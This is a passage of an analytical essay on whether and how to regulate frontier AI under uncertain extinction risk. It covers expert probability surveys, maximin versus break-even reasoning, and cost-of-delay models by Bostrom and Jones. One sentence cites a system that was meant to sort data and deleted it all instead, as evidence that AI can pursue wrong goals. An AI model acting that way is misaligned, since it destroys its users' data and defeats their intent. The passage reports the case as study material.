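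The organisers had adapted their question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

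Experts gave worrying estimates long before current systems existed. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents put the chance that superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. "Bad" includes many outcomes besides extinction, so this figure is not comparable with the later ones.

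Well-known individuals disagree even more than these groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 20% from Bengio, both pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and close to zero from others. Many of these people gave no time frame. Some meant extinction and others a permanent loss of human control. Their figures also depend heavily on what they assumed about technical progress and how governments would respond.

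Some forecasters make such assumptions explicit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for fast and slow AI progress. The median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four, and a 5% chance that the total will reach five or more. Experts also predict that cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Such forecasts are more useful to a regulator than a single probability of doom, because a regulator wants to know how much difference a policy would make. But a law that slows AI down would have other effects too, so the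 difference between the fast and slow forecasts is not a measure of the law's effect.

The meaning of a forecast also depends on the exact question asked. The same institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, announced in *Introducing LEAP*. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched events. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected that the question had asked for something else.

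### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates of extinction risk. They made the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

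One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as car insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There is no comparable group of past events for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't tell from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

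Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, know how the frequency of asteroid impacts varies with size, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones nobody has seen. No similar theory covers technological progress and the behaviour of governments.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor look at a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with training and strong records in forecasting) spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed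 their minds. Their explanations resembled ordinary speculation, for example about whether an AI would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

A good record on everyday events is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second never reports a figure below 1%, so a one-in-a-million danger comes out as one in a hundred. The first is clearly better, but we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores. Underestimates, by contrast, can ruin a score. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance at all receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so one who is unsure has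 a reason to choose a high figure.

They suspect the published estimates are too high for other reasons. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Averaging many answers does not remove a bias that most respondents share.

All this makes a strong case against treating 3% or 25% as a measurement. The policy implications are less clear, because an argument that no one can estimate the probability is also an argument that Rawls's first condition holds. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, expected-value arguments for restricting AI fail, but worst-case arguments become available.

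They also oppose restrictions on political grounds. In their view, a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. They would accept only policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk of extinction is negligible. This is stricter than the bounded-cost rule, which allows a society to accept some loss for protection it may turn out not to need. They also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. As one reader commented under the essay, this is itself a confident judgement about the likelihood of extinction, and uncertainty should count against it too.

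### Tokson's reply

The law professor Matthew Tokson answered them a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He says governments have long regulated dangers that nobody could quantify precisely, including climate change and pandemics. He thinks a rule against acting on beliefs that reasonable people can reject would invalidate a large part of existing law. Tokson recommends maximin when a new technology brings a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and the probabilities are uncertain, and he considers AI a prime example.

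Tokson is right that uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing. But he says regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, which, as stated, is maximin with no limit on cost. Elsewhere he accepts that AI's likely benefits could outweigh its likely harms and make regulation a mistake. He also had a modest measure in mind, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. His argument supports similarly modest measures much better than it supports a ban.

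He also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave extinction or its equivalent a probability of at least 10%. In the 2023 survey of researchers, only the question wording with the highest result produced a majority, and it was a narrow one.

His other argument is that the probability is less unknown than the critics suppose. We can divide an AI catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each from experience and multiply the results. We can judge whether people will build AI that surpasses them generally by looking at the tasks on which it already does. We can judge whether such an AI would pursue the wrong goals by looking at existing failures, such as a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and instead deleted it all. We can also learn something about the final step from the fate of species that met more capable competitors. Human beings have raised the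 extinction rate to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

The method is reasonable, but multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that we put the first step between 20% and 90%, the second (given the first) between 5% and 50%, and the last (given both) between 2% and 50%. The low figures multiply to 0.02% and the high ones to 22.5%, more than a thousand times as high. Dividing the problem into steps therefore helps locate the disagreement but does little to reduce it.

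The method is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to maximin. If the component estimates were good enough to produce a reliable probability, a regulator should calculate expected values and would not need a worst-case rule. Tokson can defend both arguments only if the estimates are good enough to show that the danger is credible but too rough to show how probable it is. That position is coherent and close to bounded uncertainty with a very wide range.

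### An incomplete list of disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem with AI is worse than missing probabilities, because an analyst must be able to describe an event before assigning it a probability. Medicines regulators usually can describe the harms they are assessing. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is. Many of the possible harms from frontier AI have not happened, and nobody has yet imagined some of them.

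They make the point precisely with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters occurred on average once every 50 years and cost $500 billion each, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. To use the model, an analyst needs to know how often disasters happen and how large the losses are, and both require some knowledge of what can go wrong.

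The remedy Carpenter and colleagues propose has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. For AI, one group would write equally detailed scenarios, and a separate group with an underwriter's skills would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The groups would repeat the exercise regularly so that fewer events remain unimagined. The researchers expect this to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since some frightening stories look much less likely once the details are filled in. But the underwriters would still need a basis for their probabilities, and for the most extreme scenarios they would face the difficulties that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

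An incomplete list of possible outcomes probably does not defeat maximin, because human extinction is already on the list for AI, and discovering a new route to it would not make extinction any worse. It matters more that the list may omit lesser catastrophes, unimagined harms that a restriction on AI could cause, and unimagined benefits that it would prevent. A regulator who allows for unforeseen effects of AI but not of restricting it has not applied the rule fairly.

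### Is the probability ever really unknown?

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. People who drive instead of flying, or stay home during a pandemic, reveal roughly how likely they think various dangers are. Regulators do the same when they permit or forbid a technology. If this is all that probability means, a probability is always available, and maximin loses its main justification.

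Sunstein accepts that people's choices can reveal the probabilities they assign, but denies that this answers Knight. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He imagines an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green in an undisclosed proportion. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. You can choose to draw, but we can't learn anything about what is in the urn from your willingness to do so. He then asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He thinks no past frequency could answer this, and he can't see what basis someone who treats probability as a degree of belief would have for an answer either.

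This reply succeeds if the question is whether the number deserves to guide policy. It is less decisive against someone who says that a regulator must act anyway and will do better by stating a rough probability and revising it than by pretending to have none. An explicit guess at least lets other people see what a decision depends on. The two sides disagree about how weak the grounds for a number can be before it becomes misleading, and the tournament results suggest that the grounds are very weak for AI.

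A milder objection is that Knightian uncertainty exists but is rare, and Sunstein largely agrees. Regulators can often estimate probabilities from past frequencies. When they can't, they may be able to assign probabilities to the possible probabilities, or to say that the chance of a catastrophe is, for example, above 1% and below 5%. He thinks most regulatory problems involve bounded uncertainty at worst, though "exotic cases do arise", and he believes we are living with some of them. Someone applying the rule to AI therefore needs to explain why no one can defend a range narrow enough to settle the decision, and expert disagreement alone does not show that.

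### When only the range is known

Maximin is much harder to defend once a regulator knows the range of possible probabilities, since even the highest may be tiny. Break-even analysis is usually better. The regulator works out how large a measure's benefits would have to be to cover its cost, then checks whether they fall above or below that level.

Sunstein's cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of at least $150 million, so it passes this check. His ban on a new technology fails because it would give up at least $600 million to save $500 million.

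For a catastrophe, it is more convenient to express the same comparison as a probability. Let C be everything that a precaution sacrifices, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and r the share of the catastrophe's probability that the precaution removes. If the catastrophe would otherwise have probability p, the expected benefit of the precaution is p × r × L. Setting this equal to C gives the break-even probability:

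p* = C ÷ (r × L)

The precaution has a positive expected value if p is above the break-even probability, p*. Suppose the cybersecurity rule would eliminate the risk of a $50 billion attack. Expected benefits of $150 million to $5 billion then correspond to an attack probability of 0.3% to 10%. That whole range is above p*, which is the rule's $100 million cost divided by $50 billion, or 0.2%.

A hypothetical precaution that costs $100 billion and halves the probability of a $10 trillion disaster breaks even if that probability is 2%. If the regulator is confident that the probability lies between 3% and 30%, the precaution is worthwhile, and if the range is 0.1% to 1%, it is not. If the range is 1% to 10%, the regulator cannot tell from this analysis whether the precaution is worthwhile. The hardest case Sunstein describes is similar, because the harms and benefits could each be anywhere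 from zero to $900 billion or more. In that case, the regulator has to rely mostly on his questions about how bad the worst case is and how much would be given up by taking the precaution.

The break-even probability also depends heavily on r, which people who argue about the probability of doom seldom mention. If the same precaution removed only a tenth of the danger, its break-even probability would rise from 2% to 10%. L matters just as much, and if it is infinite, the break-even probability is zero whatever the precaution costs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare treating extinction as an infinite loss with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A regulator who wants the formula to distinguish between precautions must put a finite value on extinction, however large.

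The lowest and highest published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe show how far opinions differ, but the true probability, p, could lie outside the range that most experts give. A regulator can work out the break-even probability, p*, first and then ask only whether p is above it, which is often easier than estimating p. If a precaution against extinction by 2100 had a break-even probability of 0.1%, it would be worthwhile on both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the two groups would not need to resolve their dispute. If the break-even probability were 2%, the precaution would be worthwhile only if the AI experts were nearer the truth.

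## Counting what a restriction on AI would cost

The break-even probability of a restriction on frontier AI rises with C, everything the restriction sacrifices, and estimates of C differ widely. On one calculation, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is worth building even with a 96% chance that it kills everyone, while on another, a 0.3% chance is already too high. The difference comes mainly from which losses each calculation includes and how it values them.

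### Spending, growth and lives

Compliance spending is what developers pay to obey a rule and regulators pay to enforce it, for example on staff, tests and inspections. It is the easiest cost to estimate because most of it appears in somebody's accounts. It may also be the least important, since a one-sentence ban on training new models would involve little paperwork but might be the most expensive measure.

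Growth forgone is the extra value the economy would have produced with better AI. Developers' lost revenue is a poor measure of it. Revenue can overstate the loss because customers who can't buy a new model will spend the money on something else, perhaps an older model, and society loses only the difference in value between the two. Developers can also use the chips they would have needed for training to run existing models. But revenue can also understate the loss, because a model may be worth far more to its users than they pay for it.

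A restriction also leads to deaths if it delays treatments or safer technology. The number of deaths is roughly the number of lives the advance would save each year, multiplied by the years of delay. For example, a one-year delay to a medicine that would save a million people annually leads to a million deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At present, a year's delay could therefore lead to at most 62 million deaths, and only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the first day.

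We can compare these numbers with the risk of extinction by counting deaths alone. There are about eight billion people, so a delay that leads to 62 million additional deaths breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.78 percentage points. A delay that leads to one million additional deaths breaks even at 0.0125 points. This comparison ignores future generations and the number of years each person loses, but it shows that the break-even point depends heavily on the medical forecast.

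### The cost depends on what would happen otherwise

Each of these costs is the difference between a future with the restriction and one without it. Suppose new models would help discover a drug that then needs eight years of clinical trials. A one-year pause in training would delay the drug by a year at most, and wouldn't delay it if existing models could make the same discovery. If researchers were about to find the drug without AI, the pause would cause few additional deaths.

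Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, made the "product overhang" argument in an interview with Tom Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He thinks that if all training of new models stopped, current models would still produce an enormous wave of growth, because people have only begun to learn how to use them. In his view, that learning could continue for ten years.

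Suppose an economy would grow by 4% a year with ever better models, by 3% with existing models alone and by 2% with no AI. After a ten-year halt on training, income would be about 9% lower than without the halt. Someone who forgot that people could keep using existing models would put the loss at about 18%.

Irving favours slowing AI down but admits there is a trade-off, because stronger models can do more things, probably more cheaply. When Reed asked why the overhang was not already visible in growth statistics, Irving pointed to the widespread use of coding systems and his own experience of learning to use models better. That is reasonable evidence that an overhang exists, but it doesn't establish the overhang's size. The overhang also matters more for a short pause than for a long halt, since people will eventually run out of new uses for old models. And it may do little for medicine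 if the most valuable discoveries require abilities that existing models lack.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to count the lives lost through delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon anyway, and success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that everyone alive today is in a similar position, because everyone will die of something unless medicine improves radically.

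His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

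(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom considers the assumptions conservative because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and infectious diseases, which still kill 20-year-olds.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so he next lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting has a cost because people keep dying. If p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching today, m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and k is the rate at which the extinction risk declines, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

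ln[p₀ × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ k

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
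| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Each percentage is a share of the remaining risk. Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The long delays are for high risks that fall at a slow or moderate rate.

The same formula gives the risk that remains at the best launch date. If safety improves by 10% a year and some delay is worthwhile, that risk is 18.6%, whatever the risk was at the start. Under the model, it is therefore best to launch while there is still almost a one in five chance of killing everyone, because by then waiting another year would lose more to ordinary deaths than the extra safety research would save.

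### How far the 97% depends on its inputs

The tolerable risk depends most on how long AI would extend people's lives. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 33%.

The model also assumes that an AI that doesn't kill everyone will certainly deliver the medicine. If survivors instead have only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years and otherwise keep their 40, the tolerable risk falls to 77%. If the chance is 1%, it falls to 25%.

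Bostrom considers what happens if people care less about years in the distant future. In his formulas, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. It also lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years when the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the tolerable risk with discounting rises to 72%.

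Bostrom also allows each extra year of life to be worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He uses a mild version of this preference, based on studies of how people value health. In a simple choice between 40 certain years and a gamble on 1,400, it lowers the tolerable risk of death only to about 93%. Someone who considers a life of about 70 years complete would accept much less risk and wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less worth extending only because it now brings illness and loneliness.

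His assumption of a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year overstates the deaths during a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day implies only 62 million. The constant rate gets average life expectancy right by spreading deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the actual death rate in his formula lowers the risk at which it is best to stop waiting from 18.6% to about 6%.

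In his more elaborate models, he assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of these models it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Whose lives, and whose choice?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, but this approach does not count that as a loss. He acknowledges this limit and leaves the perspective that includes future generations to later work. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

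In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that a certain moral view would imply this. He also objects that the model measures well-being instead of what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd, and that few would say even 1%. And he thinks a step this momentous requires the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom does not mention.

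Bostrom has replied to similar objections from other readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his overall position, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He did the same in several earlier papers for the opposite view, in which future generations dominate. He adds that governments already spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. He also says in the paper that while some people would wait for the sake of their grandchildren, others would hurry for the sake of their parents.

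These replies justify doing the calculation, but not using 97% as a limit for policy. Even a modest concern for future people changes the result. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is 8 months. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. But Häggström's objections do not remove the loss that Bostrom describes. People who die because a treatment came too late have lost something, whatever we think about future generations, and a supporter of a long halt has to count those deaths.

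### Jones on growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth, with longer life as an added benefit. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times as much. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this multiple is less than the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

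With an annual risk of 1%, growth divided by risk is 10, so the society should start using the AI and stop when people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would become 55 times as high, at a total risk of extinction of about one in three. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. With an annual risk of 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, and the society should never start.

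Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His second model avoids them by working out the highest one-time risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI raises growth to 10%, or produces infinite consumption immediately, and it may also double life expectancy to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

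| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so for people who are already comfortable, even infinite wealth is not worth much risk. Longer life is different because people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another. Most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore comes from medicine, and very little from growth.

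Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. It lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't reduce mortality, because extinction destroys more of what matters. If AI does reduce mortality, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because many future generations would live longer.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) do a similar calculation and get a much lower limit of 0.28%. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, that γ is 1.5 and that people discount the future at 3% a year. Much of the gap between their 0.28% and Bostrom's 97% is due to the gain each calculation assumes, which is faster growth in theirs and 1,360 extra years of life in his.

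Jones's models leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, but Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) includes it. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best length of a pause. With the error corrected, pausing was worthwhile in some cases. Such a model is more reliable if its conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs and, ideally, if someone else has run the code.

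### How much is it worth paying?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

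How much to spend depends on both willingness to pay and how well the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1% and comes at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

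He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. Under his main assumptions, a risk of 0.1% is too low to justify any spending.

The valuation of life also gives a rough way to price a restriction. Suppose a restriction lowers US GDP by 1% for ten years, which costs about $8,500 per person in total. At $10 million a life, this is worth paying if the restriction reduces everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. A restriction that would halve the risk of extinction therefore breaks even if that risk is 0.17%. Counting any deaths the restriction causes by delaying medicine would raise this break-even probability.

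None of this depends on the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes than governments now undertake. They warn that arguments based on the far future would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments cannot impose. So a defender of an expensive precaution has good reason to show first that it is worthwhile for the present population.

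### Miracles

The miracles that Sunstein wants regulators to consider are extraordinarily good results with a low or unknown probability. In *Maximin*, he describes them as a possible mirror image of worst cases. The legal scholar Arden Rowell develops the idea at length in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), using examples such as a cure for cancer and the eradication of mosquito-borne disease. She argues that regulators have learned to take catastrophes seriously but have no comparable habit of considering extreme benefits. This is partly, she suggests, because people see a catastrophe as a loss and a miracle as a gain, and losses affect them more.

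Maximin makes this neglect worse, because a cure that a ban prevents counts only if it changes one of the worst outcomes. Under the bounded-cost rule, the lost cure counts as a loss caused by the precaution.

Opponents of precaution towards AI rely heavily on the losses it would cause. In a 2019 report for a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that applying the precautionary principle to AI would hold back growth and social progress. The legal scholar John McGinnis has argued against regulation aimed at AI's existential threat, partly because it would slow a technology with very large benefits. These arguments work well against the strong precautionary principle, which ignores what society gives up, but they are weaker against a rule that already limits the cost of a precaution. Critics of such a rule have to show that a particular restriction would cause large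 losses.

We should hold predicted miracles to the same standard of credibility as predicted catastrophes. Someone should be able to describe the steps that lead to the miracle, and people should have observed some of them. Medical advances from AI seem to meet this standard, since researchers already use AI in drug discovery. There is much less evidence for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a pause postpones a cure by two years, it will come too late for those who die in the meantime, but others will still get it, whereas extinction is permanent. This asymmetry favours short restrictions, but it largely disappears for an indefinite halt, which might prevent the miracle permanently.

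### Lives, growth and extinction on one scale

Bostrom converts every loss into years of life, and Jones converts them into well-being or money. Both conversions imply that a policy certain to kill a tenth of humanity is as bad as one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people would consider the second policy worse and would therefore accept less risk. The $10 million value of a life is also limited, because it is based on how people deal with small risks to individuals and because nobody could be compensated after extinction.

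Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that one defence of the precautionary principle fails. Some philosophers think that certain losses have no common scale, and a few have defended the principle on this ground, reasoning that if we can't say how many years of economic growth are worth a given chance of extinction, perhaps we should simply avoid the extinction. One of Stewart's examples of a difficult choice is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay major improvements in millions of lives.

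He considers a weak form of the principle, under which an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad catastrophe. He then makes the very modest assumption that in at least one such case the more dangerous option is acceptable, perhaps because it offers much more if things go well. The two statements contradict each other, even if nobody can rank the options on a single scale or say how likely most events are.

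The proof is short because the statements are nearly opposites. A defender of strict precaution must either reject every trade-off of this kind, however small the extra danger and however large the benefit, or give up the strict principle. The bounded-cost rule already allows trade-offs, so Stewart's result supports having a cost condition, but it doesn't establish where to set the limit.

Stewart discusses an alternative that weighs trade-offs before applying precaution. A regulator starts with a range of defensible probabilities and, if necessary, a range of defensible values for the different losses. The regulator discards any option that is not the best under at least one combination of these, then uses a cautious rule to choose among the rest. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and its probability is between 1% and 10%. Doing nothing has no upfront cost, a moderate restriction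 costs 10 and halves the risk, and a severe one costs 200 and eliminates it. Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if the probability is below 2%, and the moderate restriction does if it is above 2%. The regulator therefore discards the severe restriction, which is never the best, although plain maximin would have selected it. A cautious regulator would then choose the moderate restriction, because its expected loss is at most 60, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

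This method works even when people disagree about how to compare losses, provided the regulator can defend a range of values. If one group thinks a year of growth is worth 10,000 lives and another thinks it is worth a million, the regulator can check whether both figures lead to the same choice, and often they will.

### Probabilities inside the estimates

Maximin's defenders say that nobody can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe. Some of these estimates of cost depend on such a probability, and others do not:

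| Estimate | Does it need a probability of extinction? | What else does it assume? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 97% limit | No, the limit is the result | Survivors live another 1,400 years on average |
| Bostrom's delays | Yes, and the rate at which it falls | The same gain in life expectancy |
| Jones's 40 years of AI use | Yes, 1% a year | 10% growth |
| Jones's limits for a one-time risk | No, the limits are the result | Growth and life expectancy after success |
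| Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit | No, the limit is the result | 30% growth |
| Jones's 15.8% of GDP | Yes, 1% in total | How well the spending works |

Someone who believes the probability is unknowable cannot consistently cite Bostrom's delays or Jones's 15.8%. They can still use the limits as they would a break-even probability, by asking whether the risk might plausibly be higher. But every limit depends on a forecast of what happens if AI does not kill everyone, and these forecasts are at least as speculative as forecasts of extinction, since we have no past cases of superintelligence curing ageing either. A critic who rejects a 5% chance of extinction as guesswork but treats the loss of 30% growth as a known cost of regulation is applying two standards.

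A regulator can estimate the cost of a restriction twice, first assuming that new AI would bring modest benefits and then assuming the largest benefits that pass the credibility test. The restriction meets the bounded-cost condition if its cost is tolerable even with the largest benefits, and fails if its cost is ruinous even with modest ones. If the answer depends on which forecast is right, the regulator should say so and explain why they trust one forecast more than the other.

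## Checking whether the restriction could itself cause a catastrophe

Some opponents of restrictions on frontier AI argue that a restriction could start a war or bring on the AI disaster its supporters fear. This objection is more serious than slower growth or delayed medicines, which a society can survive. If the opponents are right, the restriction fails the bounded-cost condition even if it costs almost nothing to run.

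### When both worst cases are catastrophic

Sunstein's example of this problem is a preventive war, which a government starts now to stop an enemy from becoming dangerous later. Suppose the government fears that a hostile state will acquire nuclear weapons and use them. It may lose a city if it waits, but it may also lose one if it attacks, because the enemy may already have a weapon. An official who considers only one of these dangers will think that precaution either requires the war or forbids it, depending on which danger it is. Sunstein warned in 2006 that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides.

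Maximin can rank two options that both risk catastrophe if one catastrophe is less bad than the other. If the catastrophes are equally bad, it doesn't rank either option higher, even if one catastrophe is far more likely. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, though it also ignores likelihood. If waiting could turn out at −100, −10 or 0, and attacking at −100, −60 or −20, leximin favors waiting.

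Ties are more common for AI than they seem, because no restriction is certain to work. A secret project might succeed even under a worldwide ban, so the worst outcome is human extinction with or without the ban. Munthe (2020) makes the general point in *Precautionary Principle* that a principle which absolutely forbids risking some outcome rules out every option, since every option carries at least a slight risk of it. Someone who uses maximin to defend a ban therefore also relies on the claim that extinction is a credible threat without the ban but not with it.

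In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2004), accepts that the government in the war example is ignorant of the consequences whether or not it attacks, but he calls this symmetry "only apparent". He favours a rule against preventive wars, partly because people tend to overestimate their own capabilities. This reason is harder to apply to AI, because developers could overestimate their ability to control a new system and governments could also overestimate their ability to enforce a ban on it.

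### Howell on the risk of holding AI back

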